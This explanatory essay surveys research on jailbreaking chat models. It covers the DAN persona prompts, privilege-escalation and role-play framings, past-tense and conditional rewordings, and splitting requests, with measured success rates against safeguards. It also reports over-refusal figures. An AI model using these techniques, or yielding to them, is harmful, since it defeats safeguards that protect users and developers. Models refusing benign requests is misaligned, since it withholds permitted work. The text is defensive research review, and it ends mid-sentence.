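# Prompt structure in jailbreaking language models, and why robust jailbreaks are hard to generate and to prevent

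## How chat models refuse, and what a jailbreak prompt is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell chat products based on these models, and they train the models to refuse some requests, including help with weapons, malicious software and scams, as well as many less serious ones. A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The word comes from software, where jailbreaking a system means exploiting a flaw to gain privileges that its maker withheld. An attacker can jailbreak a language model by typing ordinary text into the usual chat box, without exploiting a flaw in the code.

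In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested a collection of jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT. They claim that a prompt's structure greatly affects whether it works. In its strongest form, this means that how someone asks affects the outcome more than what they ask for. They also claim that robust jailbreak prompts are hard both to generate and to prevent. These two difficulties seem to conflict, since one would expect attacks that are hard to generate to be easy to prevent. Whether both can be true depends on how refusal works mechanically and on what counts as a success.

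### One stream of tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often a less probable token is chosen. So the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

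In a chat product, the sequence includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any web pages the model has fetched and the model's own reasoning, as well as the user's last message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all this as a single continuous stream. Special markers called role tags divide the stream and label each passage with its origin. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool (the output of a web search or other program). When instructions conflict, the model should follow whichever role comes first in that list. The model's own text is further split into channels, one for the answer that the user reads and another for the reasoning that precedes it. OpenAI warns developers not to show users the reasoning, because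 it was not trained to the same safety standard as the answer.

Each tag also implies how the model should treat the passage. According to Ye and colleagues, user text is external, possibly hostile, and needs a reply; tool text is to be used but never obeyed; and the model's own reasoning is to be trusted and acted on. The application assigns the role, so a user cannot normally relabel a message. OpenAI (2024) specified this in the May 2024 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But a tag is only another token in the model's input, and no separate mechanism checks that the model respects the ranking of roles. The model has learned to respond differently to differently tagged passages, and it does not always do so. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that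 current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

### Refusal as learned behaviour

In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and picks up a fair amount of chemistry and hacking, but it isn't taught to refuse. That happens afterwards, in safety training. Developers show the model requests together with the replies they want, or they score its replies and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make high-scoring replies more probable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the training examples for biology include synthetic conversations, real ones from the company's products, and mixtures of the two. OpenAI also uses adversarial training, which means training the model on jailbreak attempts.

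This procedure makes a refusal by far the most likely continuation of a prohibited request, but it does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. For half of the requests, a grading model scored at least one of the 100 replies as a harmful answer. The true figure may well be lower, because some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and picking the worst of 100 replies multiplies the effect of the grader's mistakes. A small model from 2023 also provides little evidence about current ones. Still, the result fits the paper's description of refusal as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". On that description, a jailbreak prompt makes the suppressed answer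 more likely again.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called false refusal. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for replying safely to severe requests, compared with 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 for Sol to 0.978 for Astra. A model that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks but useless, so every defence also has to be tested for false refusals.

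### The layers around a deployed model

Since trained refusals leak, developers put other defences around the model. The usual word for the whole set, safety training included, is safeguards. A message to a well-defended model meets them in roughly this order:

1. An input filter works on the incoming message and the conversation so far. No answer exists yet.
2. The model, with its safety training, processes the entire stream, including the developer's instructions and its own reasoning.
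3. An output filter works on the answer as it appears, and can catch harmful content however innocent the question looked.
4. Account monitoring covers one customer's behaviour across many conversations, often after the fact.

The filters are themselves AI systems, usually smaller ones. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers for biology as automated systems that detect when someone asks its Claude Fable 5 model for a restricted task, or when the model produces a harmful output. OpenAI also runs classifiers on GPT-6 Astra's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check decides whether to release it. OpenAI can also switch a suspicious customer to stricter blocking, withdraw some capabilities or close the account. Anthropic adds access controls, which limit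 who may use a capability.

A prompt that gets past the second layer may fail at the third, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak, found by the company's automated search, that worked across many cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol under this jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, nearly the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. In the company's first round of testing against the safeguards, the figure was 10.0%, and after further fixes it fell to 0%. Academic experiments on downloadable models generally test only the second layer.

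### A request and its wrapping

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant, and the developer has trained it never to reveal the ginger biscuit recipe. A customer asks for the recipe, and the assistant refuses. The customer then asks for a story in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the biscuits, and the assistant lists the ingredients in the story.

The customer wanted the same thing both times. The request is what the user wants, stated plainly, and the story is the wrapping around it. Either can change without the other. The customer could use the same story to ask for the shortbread, or could make the ginger biscuit request in a poem, in Welsh, or at the end of a long list of harmless questions.

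Liu and colleagues relied on this separation when they defined a jailbreak prompt as a general template with a slot for any prohibited question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which a jailbreak attack is a transformation τ of the plain request P, and the model receives P′ = τ(P). The transformation may add text before or after the request, or translate or encode the request so that none of the original letters remain. Leaving P unchanged is a special case that serves as a natural baseline.

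Prompt structure is everything about a prompt that can vary while the request stays the same: framing, grammar, style, encoding, order, and position. A component is one structural technique, such as a story frame or translation, and a prompt may combine several. Structure and request are not completely separate, because changing the form can alter the task. If a request for baking instructions is framed as a story, for example, the baker might never mention the oven temperature.

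### Prompt injection and altered weights

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained about this in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). In Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety measures in the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application, and it works because the application joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text.

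In a jailbreak, the user wants the prohibited answer, whereas in some other attacks the user is the victim. Suppose the bakery's assistant also handles its email, and a stranger sends a message containing a buried instruction to forward the customer list. The bakery only asked for a summary of its inbox and wanted nothing prohibited.

Writers don't use the two terms consistently, though. OpenAI calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and "indirect" when the instructions are in third-party content. Liu and colleagues define jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection if the user's text imitates a higher-ranking role, which many jailbreaks don't do, so for them the two only partly overlap. Some overlap is unsurprising, because both exploit the fact that the model receives everything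 in one stream. Willison's distinction is still the useful one for judging defences, because restricting which files and accounts an assistant can access limits the damage from a malicious email but does nothing about a user who only wants text.

A third kind of attack does not depend on prompt structure. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, and then ask in plain words. Chouldechova and colleagues set such attacks aside as needing a different experimental set-up, but they count changes to the system prompt or the sampling settings as jailbreaks.

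### What counts as a success

The standard measure is the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the model gives the prohibited answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Many studies allow several tries per request and count the request as broken if any try succeeds, so that

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K tries) ÷ (all requests).

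Both the judge and K can change the result drastically. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three open-weight models. Checking only for refusal phrases gave 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. Using a language model to grade whether each reply was specific and convincing gave 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read the final replies from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it.

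If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Raising K therefore increases the chance of success without improving the prompt. For example, a prompt that works one time in a hundred has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter rule, under which a prompt counts only if it succeeds repeatedly. Success rates can drop sharply under this rule because it removes prompts that got through by luck. A prompt that works half the time will pass ten independent tries in a row about once in a thousand.

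Judging whether a prompt's structure causes a jailbreak requires knowing how often the model answers the same requests without any wrapping. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the stricter judge scored Vicuna-7B's answers as harmful for 24% of the plain requests. Two of the better-known automated attacks reached 34%, so the wrapping accounts for perhaps ten points. Translating the requests gave only 6%. These differences rest on 50 requests, and the researchers do not claim that they are statistically significant. But a high success rate on a weakly trained model is poor evidence that structure caused the harmful answers, and a study that omits the plain requests cannot show whether it did.

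A success rate also doesn't show whether the successes came from one prompt or many. A universal jailbreak is one prompt, or one technique, that works on most requests in a domain, and each study sets its own threshold. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). OpenAI requires success across many prohibited requests without redesign for each. Anthropic treats breadth as a matter of degree and proposes it as one of four scales for grading a jailbreak's severity. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that a cyberattack run through a model needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each one needs much more effort and gets worse results.

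A robust jailbreak prompt must do more than a universal one. It has to keep working across repeated tries, different requests, different models and later patches, and it has to produce useful answers. Robust prompts are hard to generate because most prompts fail at least one of these requirements. To test prevention, OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak evaluation of GPT-6 Astra gives the attacker up to n attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every one.

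## A 2023 study of 78 jailbreak prompts and its claim about structure

In spring 2023, Liu and colleagues took 78 jailbreak prompts written by ordinary users from Jailbreak Chat, a public website where people shared prompts for ChatGPT and voted on how well they worked. They then wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations, unlawful practices such as unqualified medical advice, and high-risk government decisions. They put each question into each prompt and sent the result five times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost about $402. The researchers read the replies themselves and judged whether each one broke the policy.

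This design suits a question about structure because the requests stay fixed while the wrapping changes. But the sample is skewed toward wrappings that had already worked for someone, since people had little reason to post prompts that failed. The study therefore can't show how often a newly invented wrapping would work.

### Three types and ten patterns

Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, then compared notes and revised the categories until they agreed. They ended up with ten patterns in three types:

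- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation while the user still openly wants an answer. The model might play a character or take part in an imaginary experiment.
- Attention shifting changes the task as well. The model continues a text, translates, reasons through a problem or predicts what a program would print, and the prohibited answer comes out along the way.
- Privilege escalation claims that the restrictions no longer apply, for instance because the model is in an administrator ("sudo") mode or has already been jailbroken.

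One prompt can fit several patterns. Pretending appears in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending is popular because it is easy to write, whereas translation prompts require knowledge of a second language and sudo prompts require some knowledge of computing.

The table gives their success rates by pattern. The number of prompts and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures. The last column leaves out political campaigning and government decisions, for reasons explained below.

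| Pattern | Type | Prompts | Success, all eight scenarios | Success, six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
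| Role play | Pretending | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

Liu and colleagues offer two reasons for the success of the top two patterns. These prompts claim the highest level of access, and they usually combine that claim with pretending, which makes their structure more complex. The researchers infer that this complexity makes the prompts stronger, but only up to a point. In some failed program-execution attempts, ChatGPT explained what the program did but did not answer the prohibited question, so a very complex context may confuse the model until it loses track of the request.

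### How much the pattern results can support

Each prompt had 25 attempts per scenario (five questions over five rounds). The paper records 50 attempts per scenario for simulated jailbreaking and 50 for program execution, so the results for the best and worst patterns come from two prompts each, and those for translation come from one. The results also cover only GPT-3.5, although the paper does not label them that way. Role-play prompts alone had 1,519 successes on adult content, more than GPT-4's total of 1,354 for all 78 prompts.

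With samples this small, one bad prompt can greatly lower a pattern's average. The paper gives an average and a spread for each question, and when a pattern has only two prompts, both prompts' results can be calculated from these figures. On each of the five questions about illegal activities, one program-execution prompt worked in all five rounds. The other worked four times on one question, once on two of them and never on the remaining two. The pattern's average of 62% in that scenario is far from either prompt's success rate. Embedding a request in a program may confuse the model, or one prompt may just have been badly written.

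Comparing whole types is a fairer test of the inference about complexity. Thirteen of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts also use pretending, so as a group they are the combined prompts Liu and colleagues had in mind. In the last column's six scenarios, these 14 succeeded in 89.5% of attempts on GPT-3.5, compared with 81.5% for the other 64, a modest difference in the predicted direction. But the study did not measure complexity, either by length or by number of components, and the prompts differ in many other ways. Later researchers tested combinations directly by adding and removing components under controlled conditions.

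### How much the wrapping mattered

The evidence that wrapping itself has an effect is much stronger, although the averages have two problems. The first is that OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, but the models did not refuse them. Both models answered every wrapped question in these two scenarios, and GPT-4 also answered every plain one, so a quarter of all attempts could not fail. The second is that the text gives GPT-4's average success rate as 87.20%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5. The tables give 74.6% for GPT-4.

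In the six scenarios where the models did refuse, GPT-4 answered 8 of 150 plain questions (5.3%) and 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) when the same questions were wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Even allowing for the small number of plain attempts and the preselected prompts, the 61-point difference is hard to explain by anything except the wrapping. GPT-3.5 answered even more of the wrapped questions (82.9%), but the researchers reported no plain baseline for it.

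Success also depended on the topic of the request. When questions were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, the success rate against GPT-4 ranged from 45.2% for harmful content to 76.5% for fraud. When they were asked plainly, GPT-4 refused every question about fraud and none about campaigning. A prompt's structure can only help if the model would otherwise refuse. In a pilot test by Liu and colleagues, every attempt succeeded on Meta's early LLaMA models, which had no mechanism for blocking prohibited questions.

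The study gives good evidence that wrapping greatly affected whether these models refused, but only weak evidence about which wrapping works best. It ends with proposals to generate new prompts by breaking old ones into components and altering them, and to prevent jailbreaks by retraining models, detecting suspicious inputs and monitoring outputs.

### DAN and the effect of patches

The best-known prompts in the collection are the DAN family, short for "Do Anything Now". They tell ChatGPT to play a second AI that does not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Liu and colleagues compared four versions, with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Fifty of each version's successes came from the two unrestricted scenarios. Without those scenarios, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 150, a difference of 71 percentage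 points between two versions of the same basic idea.

The researchers explain this as an arms race, in which OpenAI learned to block the older versions and users wrote new ones. The explanation is plausible, but three of the four versions have the same creation date, 25 February 2023, so the dates show little about their order. A single round of tests also can't show whether a prompt succeeded because it was better built or because OpenAI hadn't yet learned to block it. If novelty explains the difference, how well a prompt's structure works depends on what the developer has already seen.

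Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, had better evidence on this point, because they sent the same prompts to successive versions of GPT-3.5. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, including 79 from the site that Liu and colleagues had used. They grouped the jailbreak prompts by similar wording into 131 families, most of them tiny. The original DAN family was the earliest of the large ones. It appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and stopped spreading after October. Most of the prompt writers seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt did so only once.

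The researchers combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions on 13 topics, asking each question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak prompt. The high baseline again comes from topics that the model rarely refused, such as financial advice. For fraud, the jailbreak prompts raised the rate from 0.7% to 63.2%. For political lobbying, they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, because some prompts led the model to refuse questions that it would otherwise have answered. Under one persona, for example, the model declined to write campaign emails because the task didn't fit the role.

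The June version gave almost the same results. On the November version, the average for wrapped questions fell to 10.3%, while the rate for plain questions stayed at 41.6%. That version also refused to answer one plus one when the researchers put it inside prompts that no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised known jailbreak prompts. If so, it recognised them partly by their wording, since light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Some of these prompts' earlier success therefore came from their novelty.

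The exact percentages deserve some caution because Shen and colleagues used a language model as the judge. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested that method, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, on 330 replies they had labelled by hand. None of the replies contained an obvious refusal, and the method missed every successful jailbreak among them. The experiment used different replies and possibly a different judging model, so it doesn't show that the 2023 rates were too low. The fall in November is also far too large, and too specific to wrapped questions, for a constant judging error to explain easily.

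### A finer scale and a larger collection

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts and wrote 161 malicious questions on six topics. They sorted the prompts into five categories: disguised intent, role play, structured response (which dictates the form of the answer), simulation of another AI, and hybrids. Two people coded the prompts with high agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.873, where 1 is perfect). The researchers targeted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and six annotators scored the replies from 0 (refusal) to 3 (detailed answer).

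From these scores the researchers computed two measures. The jailbreak success rate is the share of replies that score above 0, so it includes replies that neither refuse nor say anything useful. The second measure, expected maximum harmfulness, concerns the worst case. For a prompt *p*, each question *q* in the set *Q* gets five replies, and only the highest score, *s\*(q)*, counts. These maxima are then averaged:

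EMH(*p*, *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ *s\*(q)*

Hybrids came first on both measures, with a success rate of 29% and an expected maximum harmfulness of 0.95 out of 3. Simulation of another AI followed at 27% and 0.91. Structured response came last, at 20% and 0.70. The order fits what Liu and colleagues had proposed, since the hybrids combine several strategies and the structured responses include program execution. But the best and worst success rates differ by only nine percentage points, while the standard deviations within the categories are around 40 points, so knowing a prompt's category helps very little in predicting whether it will work.

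The topic of the request made a bigger difference in this collection than the choice between broad kinds of wrapping. Role-play prompts, for instance, succeeded in 12% of attempts at explicit content and 35% of attempts at misinformation, and the other categories show similar gaps. This limits the strongest version of the 2023 claim, that how someone asks matters more than what they ask for. Whether a request has a wrapping at all can still matter a great deal, as GPT-4's jump from 5.3% to 66.1% shows.

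The overall rates are also far below those of Liu and colleagues, even though Yu and colleagues counted any reply short of a refusal as a success. The two studies used different prompts and questions, and one of the models also differed, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from better safety training.

Both of the larger collections offer a rough test of complexity, using prompt length as a stand-in. Yu and colleagues found a positive correlation between a prompt's length and its success rate on ChatGPT, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.26 (p < 0.001). Shen and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.16, which was not significant (p = 0.257). These results conflict less than they seem to, because Shen and colleagues had only 55 prompts in their main test, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably. The correlation Yu and colleagues found was also weak, with a Pearson coefficient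 of 0.21, which means that length accounts for about 4% of the variation in success. Longer prompts may do slightly better, but making a prompt longer does not reliably make it succeed. Length is also a poor measure of structure, because a long prompt may just repeat the same thing.

### Taking one prompt apart

Only four of the 448 prompts worked broadly, which Yu and colleagues defined as having an average success rate above 50% and an expected maximum harmfulness above 1 across all questions and all three models. They then ran an ablation on the strongest of the four, removing or weakening one part at a time and measuring what changed. This is much closer to a direct test of structure than sorting finished prompts into categories.

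Changing the names of the prompt's fictional characters had little effect. Removing either all the emphasis on the persona's lack of ethics or all the statements that it never refuses cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these parts lowered it less. Removing the demand for detailed answers barely affected whether the model refused, but it made the worst replies less detailed. So some components helped the prompt get past the refusal, while another made the answer more useful. Repetition also helped, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it keeps the key instructions from getting lost among the fictional details.

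That fits the idea that structure has parts with separate effects. But the evidence comes from one prompt, chosen because it was the strongest and tested only on misinformation. Removing components one at a time also can't fully show how they interact.

Yu and colleagues then studied how people come up with such prompts. They asked 92 volunteers to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with unlimited attempts. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more experienced. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experienced participants began by simply asking, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Participants succeeded when they built a context around the request. Some novices found a kind of disguise that the researchers had not seen in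 the 448 collected prompts, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

Experienced participants did better overall, though expertise was self-reported. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116). The researchers also automated the process, using one language model to revise failed prompts and another to rate the replies. Of 766 prompts that failed in the user study, 729 worked within 100 rounds of revision. Generating a working prompt was therefore easy for a single mild request and a 2023 model. However, only four of 448 prompts were broadly effective, which better indicates how hard it was to find a robust one.

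### Newer models and a different ranking

The rates from 2023 and 2024 were measured on models that OpenAI and Google have long since replaced. Huang and colleagues tested 11 older jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, counting a success only when the reply fully answered the original question. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Several also did much worse than their creators had reported. Huang and colleagues attribute this to prompts that change the meaning of the request by restating it or breaking it up, so the model complies but answers the wrong question.

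*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports refusal rates for seven models by type of wrapping. Across 15 types, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused an average of 70.3% of prompts, GPT-4o 87.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.2%. All seven models refused fictional scenarios least often, with GPT-3.5 Turbo refusing only 20%, GPT-4o 40% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%. This is the best sign in any of these studies that one kind of structure has a lasting advantage, but a large caveat is that a story can leave out the harmful part. The reported scores imply that only 73 (22%) of the 330 hand-labelled replies used by Huang and colleagues answered the question.

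Other evidence goes against any stable ranking. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined earlier classifications into a taxonomy of seven families and used it to label 1,364 conversations. The conversations came from 48 master's students in Rome, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They succeeded 185 times. The success rates by family were:

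| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (false premises, planted examples or gradual escalation within the chat) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

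Every family succeeded more often than the plain requests, which agrees with the earlier studies. But privilege escalation, the type behind the two most successful patterns in 2023, came second to last. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, a higher rate than any whole family, but the sample is tiny. The students chose their own techniques and often mixed them, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Some tasks, such as extracting a secret word, weren't requests for harmful content. The figures are another reason to distrust the 2023 ranking, but they can't establish a new one.

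Rankings also depend on the judge. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasion-based prompts ranked first of eight methods when the judge was a language model, scoring 52.7%, but they scored 6.7% when the judge was a classifier trained on human preferences.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether a taxonomy helps a defender. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak, and asked whether the user was attempting one. It flagged 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. Because all 91 conversations were attacks, the test could not measure false alarms. GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it named on average only 26% of the families that the human annotators had marked.

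## What counts as structure, and experiments that change only the form of a request

Rankings of whole jailbreak prompts are unstable partly because each prompt changes many things at once. A DAN prompt adds a character, rules, a tone and a lot of extra text, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered. A cleaner experiment changes one aspect of the form and keeps the request the same, which requires a way to check that the request hasn't changed.

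### A test for structure

Two prompts contain the same request if the same answer would satisfy both users and a developer would have the same reasons for refusing both. Any remaining difference between the prompts is structure. It comes in five broad kinds, which the bakery assistant and its secret ginger biscuit recipe can illustrate:

- Framing is the situation that a prompt sets up around the request, such as the story about the baker and the apprentice.
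- Grammar is the form of the sentence. The customer asks a question instead of giving a command.
- Style is the choice of words, tone and literary form. The customer writes in rhyme or in legal jargon.
- Encoding is the language or set of symbols. The customer writes in Welsh or in Morse code.
- Position is where the request stands in the model's stream of text, and the apparent speaker is whoever seems to have written it. The customer puts the request at the end of a long list, or imitates the bakery's owner.

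These kinds overlap, since a poem usually has a speaker and a scene as well as a metre. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also separate request from structure, but they call the harmful outcome a hazard (violent crime, for example) and the means of getting it an attack (role play, for example). Researchers can combine any attack with any hazard, so they can hold one fixed and vary the other.

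### Hard cases

Changing only the tense of a request can widen the range of acceptable answers. If the customer asks how the bakery used to make its ginger biscuits, the assistant could give the recipe or a short history of the shop. The history would answer that question without giving the customer the recipe they originally wanted. An experiment on tense therefore has to judge each reply against the original request, not the reworded one.

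Verse raises a similar problem, because a metaphor can obscure what the writer wants. Someone who sends a poem about the warmth and spice of the baker's secret might want the recipe, the oven temperature or just another poem. Verse counts as structure only when a reader can still tell what the request is.

Deleting a stated bad intention fails the test. Suppose the customer first asks for the recipe "so that I can sell copies of your biscuits" and then asks again without the explanation. The same answer would satisfy both requests, but the bakery has lost one of its reasons to refuse, so the content has changed. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this kind of change. It tests 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in three versions with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. In its scheme, the right response is full help for the harmless version,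 limited help for the ambiguous one, and a refusal or a safer alternative for the malicious one. A model that answers the harmless version and refuses the malicious one is therefore working as intended and has not been jailbroken.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that models refused far fewer requests from standard test sets after rewriting removed the openly incriminating wording. The rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings, so it may have changed their content as well as their form.

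Splitting a request into innocent parts is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on whether the unit is the message or the conversation. The customer might ask in separate messages how much flour the biscuits need, which spices go in and how hot the oven should be. Each message asks for something different and more innocent than the original request, so a study of single messages would have to call this a change of content. But by the end of the conversation the customer has the whole recipe, and the division looks like structure. Maple and colleagues left out attacks that run over several messages, and the experiments on tense, grammar and verse also used single messages, so they can't show how much splitting helps.

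### Past-tense questions

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from a public test set and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each one as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request, with a new rewording each time, and counted a success if any attempt worked. If *R* is the original request and *P* the reworded prompt, an attempt works when

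Judge(Model(*P*), *R*) = yes.

The judge thus compares the reply with *R*, which deals with the problem of harmless history lessons, provided the judge is accurate.

With GPT-4 as the judge, making 20 past-tense attempts per request raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 1% for direct requests to 88%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. A single past-tense attempt succeeded less often, but still worked against GPT-4o 57% of the time. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the 20-attempt rates were lower, at 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though far above the rates for direct requests.

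Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat historical questions as more innocent. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The form of a request also affected the input filter that OpenAI had put in front of its o1 reasoning models. The filter blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. Past-tense requests succeeded against o1-preview 78% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought many of the replies were too general to be much use to an attacker. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0% with one mixture of training data, but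 the model also went from refusing 3% of borderline but harmless requests to refusing 22%.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current ones. A flaw in the design matters more for the question of structure. The rewording changed the tense of the requests and also turned them from commands into questions, so either change could have caused the effect.

### Eight grammatical forms

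Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two. They took the same 100 harmful requests, phrased as commands, and used a language model to rewrite each in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional (which poses the request as a hypothetical), a noun phrase, and four kinds of question (present tense, past tense, future tense and passive voice). They checked samples by hand. They then sent every version ten times to each of 16 open-weight models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a jailbreak as successful if at least one of the ten replies was harmful.

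All 16 models did worst on the conditional form. The gap between commands and conditionals ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Because the worst form was the same for every model, these gaps are not just the result of picking each model's worst score. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the larger model had the larger gap. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the attack success rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so both changes contributed to the 2024 result.

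Allowing ten tries accounts for some of these gaps. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model used for closer study, the worst-case rise was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with one reply generated without randomness. WildGuard, a language model trained to spot refusals and harmful replies, judged the results. Its labels matched human labels on 91.7% of 120 replies. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labeled the reply a refusal and the human labeled it compliance, so it probably understated the success rates a little.

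The conditional form may soften a request's stated purpose as well as change its grammar, because a hypothetical question need not say that the user intends to do anything. An ordinary present-tense question softens the purpose much less, if at all, and it also worked better than a command. Plain questions are therefore the strongest evidence that changing only the grammar has an effect, even though the conditional form had the largest effect.

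### What happens inside the model

Models might answer reworded requests because they no longer detect the harm in them. To test this, Klerings and colleagues looked at the models' activations. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt to get a single vector *h* for each layer of the model. They did this for a set of harmful commands and a set of harmless ones on similar topics, and took the average vector of each set, μ(harmful) and μ(harmless). They then scored new prompts by

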